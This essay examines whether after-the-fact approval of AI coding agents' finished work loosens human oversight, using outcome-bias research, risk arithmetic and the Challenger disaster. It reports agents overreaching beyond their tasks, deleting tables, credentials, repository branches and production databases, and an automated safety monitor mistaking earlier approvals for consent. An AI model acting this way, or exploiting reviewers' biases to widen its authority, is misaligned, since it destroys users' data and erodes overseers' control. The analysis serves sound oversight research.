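# After-the-fact approval of AI agents' actions, and whether it widens their autonomy

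## What after-the-fact approval is, and the argument that it loosens oversight

After-the-fact approval is a reviewer's endorsement of an action that an AI agent has already completed. A programmer who hands a task to a coding agent, comes back an hour later and accepts the finished work gives this kind of approval. With prior approval, a person permits a specific action before the agent takes it. Reviewing afterwards saves time, since the person looks at one finished piece of work instead of dozens of separate steps. One argument against the practice is that it gradually loosens oversight, because people who see a good result tend to endorse whatever the agent did to reach it, and each endorsement makes it easier for the agent to do more next time.

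### Agents, permissions and overreach

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI model that "directs its own processes and tool use" to accomplish a task. Whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent plans a step, carries it out, checks the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this loop until the task is finished or it needs something from the user. Given photographs of receipts from a business trip, it might read the vendor and amount from each, pick a category and submit the claim through the company's expense system. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that users who hand a task to an agent also hand over the judgment about how to do it. The agent may therefore choose steps the user never imagined.

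A permission determines which steps the agent may carry out. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes three kinds of rule: an allow rule lets the agent use a tool freely, an ask rule makes the program stop for confirmation each time, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The software around the model enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt cannot change them. When the agent wants to run a project's tests, the user can answer "Yes", which covers that one command, or "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for future sessions in the same code repository. The saved rule is a standing permission, meaning a rule or setting that lets an agent take a kind of action in future without asking.

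An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something the user didn't want. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a practitioner who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too. This is an example of overreach, which is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, whether or not it causes harm.

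*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for testing. It counts an action as "overeager" if the prompt doesn't authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and the action either changes something in the agent's environment or reads from a location marked in advance as sensitive. The paper treats this as a problem of authorisation, separate from capability, because an agent can overreach while doing its task well. In one scenario, a user asks for a small folder to be tidied. Three of the four agents shown deleted the rubbish but also an old file holding the only copy of the production credentials, and they would still have passed a benchmark that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

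### The deleted table

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent fixes it and, along the way, deletes a database table that looks unused. Nothing breaks. The engineer sees the test pass and accepts the finished work.

The deletion is overreach, since nobody asked for it and the fix did not depend on it. How reckless it was depends on what the agent had checked first. "Looks unused" could mean that the agent had searched the code for references to the table and confirmed that a backup existed, or only that the table's name ended in "old". If a billing job read the table once a quarter, the same deletion on the same evidence would have destroyed data the company needed. Deleting a table on weak evidence is a near miss if the table turns out to be unused, because the deletion could have caused harm and only luck prevented it.

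There are real cases of this. ctoadvisor, in *Two Escapes, One Problem*, describes an agent that ran some lab work correctly on a cloud account and then, while cleaning up, deleted an unrelated storage bucket that held nothing important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists an incident from the company's own log in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Qu and colleagues cite two cases that ended badly. A Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and in 2026 a Cursor agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backup stored beside it.

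### Before, during and after

A person can review an agent's work at three points. The first is before the run, when the engineer could have denied the agent access to the database or required confirmation for every deletion. Some tools also let a user approve a whole plan at this point. These controls depend on foresight, and someone who wants a test fixed is unlikely to be thinking about unused tables. A plan would not have mentioned the deletion either if the agent only found the table halfway through.

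The engineer could have watched the commands during the run and stopped the agent when it reached the wrong one, but the agent's speed makes this difficult. Passi and Singh note that the person has to work out which information matters, and what it means, while the agent is still acting.

Review after the run can draw on a complete log, but any harm may already be beyond repair, and the log can be very long. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east, and the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Few people will read that much to check a one-line answer, so in practice the reviewer looks only at the answer.

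Most people combine these methods. In a survey of software practitioners, Salerno and colleagues found that 50.5% set limits in advance, 69.2% interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, and 52.3% check the result afterwards. These figures are rough, because the respondents were volunteers reporting their own habits. The final check must vary a good deal in thoroughness. One interviewee described working to a three-hour deadline without reading anything the agent had written: "I test it, it worked, ship it".

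### Three decisions in one click

When the engineer accepts the finished work, they can make three separate decisions with one click. The first is a verdict, a judgment of whether one past action was right given the information available at the time. The second is to accept the results, so that the fix stays in and the table stays deleted. The third is to permit the agent to do similar things in future.

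A sensible engineer might well decide these differently. Restoring a table that nobody uses is a waste of an afternoon, so the results can stand. The agent should still have asked before deleting anything, so the verdict is unfavourable, and from now on deletions need confirmation. A plain "accept" expresses none of this. Someone who reads the log a month later cannot tell whether the engineer approved of the deletion, put up with it or never noticed it. (Agency law has a doctrine for the deliberate version, ratification, under which a principal who accepts an unauthorised past act makes it count as authorised, though the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".)

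An agent can reach a good result through a bad decision even when it hasn't overstepped its authority. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and the benchmark marked it correct. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

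In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently score every run on whether the agent completed the task and whether it overreached. Across 10,000 runs on harmless requests, 19.51% included overreach, all of which a reviewer who recorded only completion would have missed. The researchers steered their tests towards the situations most likely to provoke overreach, so this figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

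### The four premises

The argument that after-the-fact approval loosens oversight runs as follows.

1. Reviewers who know that an action ended well rate the decision behind it too favourably.
2. Most overreach ends well, so most of the reviewers' errors favour approval.
3. Approval of one action widens what the agent may do next, or tends to.
4. Bad results do not narrow the agent's authority to the same degree.

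According to this argument, such a process widens agents' authority more readily than it narrows it, so their autonomy grows beyond what their record of reliability supports.

The error in the first premise is what psychologists call outcome bias, rating a decision by its result even when the result adds no information about the decision's quality. This bias alone would not cause a drift in either direction, because it makes reviewers too lenient after good results and too harsh after bad ones. The drift toward leniency comes from the second premise. Most tables that look unused are unused, so reviewers will be too lenient far more often than too harsh with an agent that deletes them on a hunch.

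Those verdicts could still be isolated mistakes. Their effect accumulates only if approval carries over to later cases, either formally, when someone saves a rule, or informally, when the reviewer stops looking so closely. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they step back after an agent has performed reliably several times. Automated reviewers can also give too much weight to an earlier approval. Anthropic uses a model to screen its coding agent's actions, and found that when the model let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent. Sometimes this was the user's approval of a similar action, though the company's engineers say one approval doesn't establish a pattern.

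A little arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on the premise about bad results. Suppose each approval widens the agent's authority by an amount *w*, each rejection narrows it by *n*, and reviewers approve a share *p* of what they see. Authority then grows on average whenever *pw* is greater than (1 − *p*)*n*. If an agent acts rightly 80% of the time and a reviewer judges every action on its merits, the reviewer approves 80% of them. One rejection must then undo four approvals to keep authority steady. If the reviewer also approves three quarters of the wrong actions because they ended well, the approval rate rises to 95%, and one rejection must undo nineteen approvals. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the fourth premise is easier to satisfy than it seems. Even if a rejection narrowed authority by as much as an approval widened it, authority would keep growing, because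 approvals are so much more common.

Others have made similar arguments. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when organisations get away with ignoring safety rules until doing so becomes part of their culture. Rehberger sees the same pattern in companies that build on language models, which relax or drop human review because "it worked last time". He is mainly concerned with attacks that have not happened yet, rather than verdicts on single actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a possible loop in which worn-out overseers approve too quickly, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, and the systems they train on them become harder to oversee. That loop begins with fatigue,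 whereas the four premises begin with good results. Rest would help a tired reviewer, but a rested and attentive one who knows how things turned out may still lean towards approval.

### When growing autonomy is no failure

The argument succeeds only if agents' autonomy grows faster than their reliability. A steady decline in supervision isn't enough to show this, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes than it did a year ago should be given more room, and continuing to check every step would waste the reviewer's attention. Reliability has to include staying within the task as well as finishing it, and the agent that deleted the table only finished it.

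Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls the healthy version "calibrated autonomy", in which the freedom an agent gets matches the risk of the task, how easily someone could undo it, and the means available for checking it. Autonomy rises only as evidence accumulates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, based on the agent's record in that class. A hundred clean test fixes would then not count toward letting the agent delete tables. The same work warns against relying on approval rates alone. If reviewers correct every proposal before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would keep making the same error without review.

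On three rival views, after-the-fact approval is not to blame for any such gap. The first is that agents gain autonomy because they have earned users' trust. In support, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed unchecked more often but also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. The second is that hindsight makes reviewers harsher, because people who know that an action went wrong overestimate how predictable the failure was. The third is that approval in advance works no better. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers who saw a clearly dangerous command before it ran stopped it only 13.6% of the time.

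## How knowing the result changes the judgment of a decision

The first premise is that a good result makes reviewers too lenient. Psychologists usually test this by describing a risky decision, varying only whether it turned out well or badly, and asking people how good the decision was. The ratings reliably differ, but it is harder to tell whether they are too high after a success or too low after a failure. The argument about agents holds only if they are too high after a success.

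### When a result is fair evidence

Taking a result into account isn't always an error. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, distinguish "actor information", which only the decision-maker has, "judge information", which only the person who later evaluates the decision has, and "joint information", which both have. The result is judge information, but it may be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, and the judge can reasonably use it that way.

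Take the engineer whose agent deleted a table, and suppose the engineer doesn't know whether the agent searched the code for references first. The engineer thinks it equally likely that the agent checked and that it guessed. Deletions break something 1% of the time after a proper check and 10% of the time after a guess. If nothing breaks, the probability that the agent checked is

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 52%.

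If something does break, the same calculation gives (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10), or about 9%. With these invented figures, the engineer should think much worse of the agent after a breakage but hardly change their opinion after a clean result.

Now suppose the engineer opens the log and sees that the agent ran no search. The actor information has become joint information, so the result is no further evidence of how careful the agent was. An engineer who still thinks better of the deletion because nothing broke is showing outcome bias. Whether a reviewer is biased therefore depends partly on how much they have read. A reviewer who looks only at the finished work has some reason to rely on the result, though only a weak one after a success.

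People can also learn from results about the odds in later decisions. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown make-up learns a little about that deck, but they would learn nothing about an ordinary deck by drawing a red card from it. If a billing job fails after an agent deletes a table, the engineer learns that old-looking tables may still be in use. That should change how the agent handles the next table, but it doesn't make the first decision worse given the evidence available at the time.

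Hindsight bias is a different error, which makes a result seem more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling people how a situation had ended and asking what probability others, who didn't know, would give to that ending. Their answers were higher than the probabilities given by people who really didn't know. An engineer who put the risk of a deletion at one in ten shows hindsight bias if, after it does no harm, she says anyone could see the table was unused. With outcome bias, she may still put the risk at one in ten but rate the deletion more highly because it did no harm. Both errors can affect the same verdict, so Baron and Hershey had to tell their subjects the odds to isolate outcome bias.

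### The bypass operation

In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decided to go ahead. The scale ran from 3, for a decision so clearly correct that the opposite would be inexcusable, to −3, for an inexcusable decision. Zero meant that operating and not operating were equally good. On average, the students rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

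The higher rating seems more accurate in terms of expected years of life. If survivors live to 70 on average, the operation offers 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 years in pain without it. But a patient could reasonably refuse an 8% chance of dying now, even if the operation adds years on average. Baron and Hershey chose 8% because pilot tests suggested it would make the decision look difficult.

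Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it succeeded. They rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the individual comparisons, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and both equally in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still rated successes higher, as did all four students who said they had ignored the results.

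The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed. When the patient made the decision about surgery instead, the gap shrank to 0.48 points but did not disappear. The third experiment used gambles, where nobody could have had inside knowledge. Forty people judged choices between sums of money, understanding that a fair roulette wheel settled every outcome. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale now running from −30 to 30, people rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. Taking the safe $200 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

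Some people may also have misread the question, because in everyday speech a "bad decision" can mean one that ended badly. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 29 people directly whether results should count and discarded the ratings of anyone who thought so. Decisions that turned out well still scored 2.90 points higher on the 60-point scale, about 5% of its range, compared with 12% in the first experiment.

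The same people also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions said hospital staff would carry out the procedure, so a death couldn't reflect on the physician's surgical skill. Predictions were 3.41 points higher after good results, again leaving out people who thought results should count. The difference is small, and in 62% of comparisons there was none. But users rely on something close to a prediction of competence when deciding how much freedom to give an agent, and here the result affected that prediction without adding any information.

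### Why results sway people

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people judge a decision by its result, which is a useful rule, but keep doing so after they have learned everything relevant. The rule is useful because bad results often come from bad decisions, and it is especially useful when the judge knows little else. This explanation is plausible, but none of their five experiments tests it directly.

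Baron and Hershey tested the idea that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. If the patient dies, for example, the risk of death would seem a stronger reason against operating. In the second experiment, 41 people rated a set of medical decisions and then the importance of the arguments on each side. When a physician had chosen surgery, people gave arguments for the operation more weight after a success. The weights did not shift when the patient had chosen surgery, or in cases about whether to order a diagnostic test, although the result affected how people rated the decisions in both. In the gambles, the weights shifted for bets the man had made but not for bets he had declined. Attention can therefore be only part of the explanation, and Baron and Hershey say they cannot account for the discrepancy.

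Some people also seem to treat luck as a personal quality. One participant in the fourth experiment wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others may not believe an experimenter who tells them that the physician had no further information. In a real review that suspicion would sometimes be justified, since a colleague may have had reasons that were not recorded. With an agent, the reviewer can at least check the log for the search that would have justified the deletion.

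### The replication

Twenty students are a small sample for a general claim about human judgment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants, each of whom read only one ending. The physician's decision received a mean rating of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. The patient's decision received 1.76 after success and 0.90 after failure.

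Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. The replication gave a *d* of 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same case in the original study.

The change of design probably accounts for some of the increase. Baron and Hershey used a within-subjects design, in which every student rated both endings of each case. Many students reported remembering and repeating their earlier rating, which pulls the two averages together. Seeing both endings also makes it easier to guess what the experiment is about. Aiyer and colleagues used a between-subjects design, so participants had no earlier rating to match. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* also notes that within-subjects designs reduce the effect,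 and suggests limiting the problem by having people rate ten decisions, then rate them again a week later with different outcomes. An engineer who accepts an agent's work sees only one ending, as the online participants did.

Participants in the replication were also asked, before giving a rating, whether the operation had succeeded, and Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have focused attention on the result. The *d* values are hard to compare because the two designs call for different calculations. With paired ratings, researchers can divide the average gap between each person's two ratings by how much that gap varies across people, which may be much less than the ratings themselves vary. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports a *d* of 1.69 from paired ratings by 46 people, so a large figure doesn't require a between-subjects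 design. The raw ratings are safer to compare because both bypass studies used the same seven-point scale. On that scale, the gap grew from 0.90 to 1.36 points for the physician and from 0.25 to 0.86 for the patient.

Unlike the students, most of the online participants thought that results should count, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people said that results should not count, and their ratings still differed by 0.75 points between success and failure. Some of the majority may have been thinking of a fair use of results, such as inferring what the physician knew. Either way, an organisation can't assume that its reviewers think results should not count and merely fail to ignore them.

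People who read that the patient lived also agreed much more about the physician's decision. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.84, compared with 1.55 among people who read that he died. Most of the first group thought the decision was correct, while the second group disagreed over whether the operation had been a reasonable risk. If reviewers of agents behave the same way, a second reviewer who also knows that an action succeeded will seldom object.

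### Judging a breach rather than a risk

The physician was entitled to recommend the operation and the man was entitled to gamble, but an agent that overreaches has no permission to act. The closest research is on ethical judgments, in which people rate conduct that was questionable from the start, and its findings are less well established.

A 2010 paper by Francesca Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman reported that chance outcomes changed people's judgments of how ethical a decision was, especially when the victim was an identified person. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of the paper's five studies, and its main preregistered analysis did not reproduce the result. Bazerman took part in the replication. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from, he wrote of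 the 2010 paper in February 2025 that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He also stated that he had never had access to the raw data.

Other evidence for the effect doesn't depend on that paper. *Assessing ethical behavior* describes two studies in which a worker's results influenced ratings of how ethically the worker had behaved. The participants were business undergraduates in one study and MBA students with full-time jobs in the other. Nobes et al. (2023) cite eleven studies as showing that outcomes strongly affect moral judgments, but one of them is the 2010 paper, so only the other ten count as separate evidence.

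Much of this literature measures blame and punishment rather than whether people think the decision was right. Baron and Hershey accept that it often makes sense to punish people more severely when the consequences are worse, because a judge rarely knows what the person knew and serious harm is some evidence of negligence. An engineer may therefore respond more strongly to an agent that wiped a production database than to one that deleted an unused table on equally thin evidence. But the engineer would be wrong to conclude that the second deletion was right. The studies of blame don't establish how often people draw that conclusion.

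### Expert reviewers

Professionals who review each other's work might separate a decision from its result better than students do. Researchers have tested this in medicine by giving doctors the same case with different endings. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) used this method with 112 practising anaesthesiologists and 21 cases in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, varying whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Every patient came to some harm, so the study compares only bad results of different severity.

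A more recent experiment does compare success with failure. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands read six cases in which a trainee had to make a diagnosis from ambiguous evidence. Only the final sentence of each case revealed whether the patient did well. The supervisors marked the trainee's reasoning from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. The average was 6.26 after good outcomes, a fairly comfortable pass, and 5.25 after bad ones, just above the failing range.

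The supervisors' written comments mostly addressed the trainee's process, even though the ending had affected the marks. A later reader could easily conclude that the supervisors had judged only the reasoning. About 88% of the critical points were specific, compared with 44% of the positive ones. If the same is true of people who review agents, their approvals will leave a less specific record than their rejections, making it hard to tell later exactly what they approved.

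### Too kind, or too harsh?

None of these comparisons between good and bad outcomes can show which group misjudged the decision. When the physician's decision scores 0.85 after a recovery and −0.05 after a death, the people who learned of the recovery may have been too generous, those who learned of the death too severe, or both. To find out, researchers need judges who don't know the result. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither the original experiment nor their own replication included any.

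*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* reports a study in which 191 participants, most of them emergency physicians, rated the quality of care in four cases with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. In three cases, they rated the care lower after a bad ending than after a good ending or none. The ending made no difference in the fourth, a headache case in which the researchers had defined the care as excellent beforehand. These findings suggest that people judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly, but give no sign that a good ending raises ratings above those given without knowing the ending.

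This weakens the case for the first premise. If reviewers who see a success reach the same verdict as reviewers who see no result, outcome bias isn't making them lenient, and hiding the result wouldn't make them stricter. These doctors' judgments better fit the rival view that hindsight makes reviewers harsher.

However, one study of four cases is thin evidence. Doctors who read a case with no ending may assume that the patient recovered, as most patients do, which would already raise their ratings. They may also approve of a colleague's care by default, which would leave little room for a good ending to raise the ratings further.

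There is better evidence that good results make people more favourable when they are deciding what should happen next. In their fifth experiment, Baron and Hershey measured people's willingness to let another student gamble for them before and after they learned how that student's choices had turned out. It tended to rise after wins and fall after losses. In *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* (2024), Redelmeier and Shafir surveyed 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians about treatments of doubtful value. Participants were more likely to continue a treatment, or recommend continuing it, if symptoms had improved slightly after the initial care, though the improvement could have been a coincidence. Neither study measured how participants judged the original decision. A good result may therefore increase people's trust in an agent even if their opinion of the action stays the same.

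The argument about agents could also hold if reviewers don't overrate decisions that end well, but simply examine them less. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. In medicine, according to *Investigators are human too*, efforts to improve patient safety have relied heavily on investigating incidents after they happen, which leaves out risky decisions that did no harm. The engineer with the deleted table would open the log if the billing job failed. If the test passes and nothing else breaks, they have little reason to look, and the agent's guess goes through without anyone having judged it.

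## When harm is rare: what a run of good results does and does not show

The second premise is that outcome bias works in both directions but favours approval overall, because most overreach ends well. That depends on how often harm occurs and how strongly good and bad results each sway the reviewer.

### How a two-way bias can favour approval

Let *p* be the chance that an action causes harm the reviewer can see. A blind reviewer, who doesn't know how the action turned out, approves a share *a*₀ of actions. Reviewers who know the result approve a share *a*g after a good one and *a*b after a bad one. Their overall approval rate is

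(1 − *p*)*a*g + *p* · *a*b.

Suppose 2% of an agent's unrequested deletions visibly break something. A reviewer who doesn't know the results approves half of the deletions. A reviewer who does know them approves 70% of the deletions that end well and 10% of those that end badly, for an overall rate of 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 10% = 68.8%. The overall rate is higher because good results are 49 times as common as bad ones, even though a bad result lowers the approval rate by 40 points and a good one raises it by only 20.

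The sign reverses when *p* rises above (*a*g − *a*₀) / (*a*g − *a*b), which here is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third. Informed reviewers would be stricter than blind ones only if more than a third of an agent's deletions broke something, and few people would keep using an agent with that record.

The reversal comes much sooner if good results hardly raise approval. This is a real possibility, since the emergency physicians described earlier rated care no higher after a good ending than with no ending. If *a*g equals *a*₀, knowing the results can only lower approval, in this example to 49.2%. But if a good result raises approval by a single point, to 51%, the overall rate is 50.2%. When harm is this rare, the premise holds only if good results make reviewers more lenient, but a small effect is enough.

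A jump in approvals after clean results doesn't by itself prove bias, because a small, justified rise in confidence can cause it. A well-calibrated reviewer's confidence after seeing results must, on average, equal their confidence beforehand. Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that a deletion was right, sees a 2% chance that it will break something, and would treat a breakage as proof that it was wrong. A clean result should then raise their confidence to 0.50 / 0.98, or about 51%. If they approve anything above 50.5%, they would now approve every such deletion that came out clean. But a rise to 70% after one clean deletion would be far more than the result justifies.

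The 2% is invented, and the true figure must vary greatly between kinds of action. The formula counts only harm that the reviewer notices. In the tests by Qu, Zhang and colleagues, an agent deleted the only copy of some credentials. A user would count that run as a success until someone needed the credentials.

### The case for earned trust

One clean result is weak evidence, but a few hundred are not. Even Baron and Hershey accept that results are a useful guide when the judge knows little else, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. Someone supervising an agent is often in a similar position. They cannot read every log, and the agent's explanation of its choices may be wrong, but they can see whether the software still works.

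Suppose a supervisor starts by treating every rate of harm from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* harmless actions by the agent, the chance that the next one does harm is 1 / (*n* + 2), a formula due to Pierre-Simon Laplace. That is about 8% after 10 actions, 1% after 100 and 0.3% after 300. Now suppose that checking an action costs $2 of the supervisor's time and always prevents the harm, which would otherwise cost $500. Checking is worthwhile only while the chance of harm exceeds 0.4%, so the supervisor should stop checking after about 250 harmless actions.

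On this view, a supervisor who relaxes as the record of good results grows is doing the job well. This is also a reply to the second premise, because if old-looking tables are almost always unused, a supervisor who stops worrying about their deletion may have correctly learned that the practice is safe.

The number of harmless actions required depends heavily on how much the harm would cost. At $500,000, the same calculation requires about 250,000 harmless actions before checking is no longer worth its cost. A record of 300 could therefore justify letting an agent edit tests unchecked, but it is far too short to justify letting the agent delete production tables unchecked.

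### The rule of three

Laplace's formula depends on what the supervisor assumes at the start. The rule of three avoids this by finding the harm rates that would make a clean record unlikely. If each action independently has a chance *h* of causing harm, the chance that *n* actions in a row are harmless is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For a harm rate of 1% and 300 actions, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher harm rate would make a clean record even less likely, so 300 harmless actions support a harm rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

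The true rate could be zero, but the record can't rule out a rate just under 1%. At that rate, an agent taking 50 such actions a day would do harm about every other day. It would take about 30,000 harmless actions to support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Even these limits hold only if the count is complete and the actions are independent, which is often not the case in agents' work. Harm may take time to appear. If a billing job reads a table once a quarter, a month without complaints is weak evidence that deleting the table was safe. If only half of all harm has appeared when the supervisor counts, a 1% limit on visible harm is a 2% limit on total harm.

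The work may also get harder, and 300 test fixes without incident are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a database migration. If the provider replaces the underlying model, the record covers only the old one. The new model may be better on average and still overreach in ways the old one did not.

Correlated failures distort the calculation most. Three hundred deletions that all assume a name ending in "old" means "unused" are close to a single test of that assumption. If the deletions fall into ten batches, each either entirely safe or entirely harmful, the supervisor has only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 1% to about 26%.

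Finally, a record built under close supervision partly reflects the supervisor's work. If the engineer stopped a dozen risky commands, the clean results show how safe the agent was with that engineer watching.

### Near misses

A count of harms also leaves out actions that nearly caused harm. A supervisor who noticed these near misses could learn that an agent was careless long before it destroyed anything. But people tend to treat near misses as successes.

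In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley argue that organisations lose a chance to learn when they don't hold managers accountable for near misses.

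In one of their later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same data on failures but gave only half of them an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read it tended to choose a riskier option. Most studies of outcome bias lack such a comparison, which suggests that escaping harm can make people bolder than they would be if they knew nothing of past results. The experiments measured people's own choices, though, not how they judged someone else's.

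A supporter of the earned-trust view could reply that surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less dangerous than it seemed. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A supervisor who learned from a clean record would relax because their estimate had fallen, so people who relax while their estimate stays the same have not learned anything about the odds.

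Expertise doesn't seem to keep people from feeling safer after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which both risk experts and members of the public chose less flood insurance after a near miss, and some chose none. People who had escaped a hurricane by chance were also less willing to evacuate when another threatened.

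Near misses can also make people less willing to take risks, as the title of Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, indicates. *How near misses*, in Crisis Response, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as harm avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which draw attention to how close the harm came. People are more likely to take precautions after a vulnerable near miss. The deleted table could be either kind, depending on how it is described. "Removed unused table, all tests pass" reads as a success, but an engineer would probably react differently to "removed table without checking for references or a backup".

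### Flying with known damage

The best-known account of an organisation growing used to near misses concerns NASA's space shuttle. In January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had already found erosion on the main O-rings after 14 of the previous 24 missions, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023).

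Diane Vaughan drew on this history for her idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the standard because it has done no harm. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how the engineers responded to the damage by adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and since the shuttle kept returning, the repairs seemed to work.

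In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings looked harmless at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had solved the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became so routine that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA did halt flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. The drift affected ambiguous faults that the shuttle appeared to tolerate, and harmless overreach by an agent is that kind of fault.

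By the rule of three, those 24 safe returns support only a failure rate below about 12%. Yet NASA's management put the risk at 1 in 100,000, according to Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*. Supporting that figure would take about 300,000 launches without a loss, or one a day for more than 800 years. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, estimated from past performance that the risk was nearer 1 in 100.

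The final launch was also outside the range of conditions in earlier flights. The forecast was about −1°C, and engineers lacked tests showing that the seals would work below 12°C. When engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, raised concerns, NASA asked them for evidence that the cold was dangerous, so the lack of data counted in favour of launching.

NASA held its Flight Readiness Review before each launch, so prior approval failed here too. Vaughan attributes this to "structural secrecy", meaning that the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information and analysis. A reviewer who approves an agent's plan based on the agent's own summary has a similar problem.

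### Objections to Vaughan's account

Allinson argues that Challenger was not lost through a routine mistake. He points out that NASA had chosen a seal design that ranked last of four on engineering grounds and had deliberately cut safety testing. On the eve of the launch, managers went ahead despite resistance from the two engineers who knew most about the O-rings. He also cites Feynman's bridge comparison. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was never meant to crack. On this account, managers disregarded a danger they could have recognised, and hiding the good results of earlier flights might have changed nothing.

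One manager's explanation fits Vaughan's account better. He said erosion was "accepted and indeed expected", so it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. But he said this after the disaster, when he had good reason to present the decision as normal.

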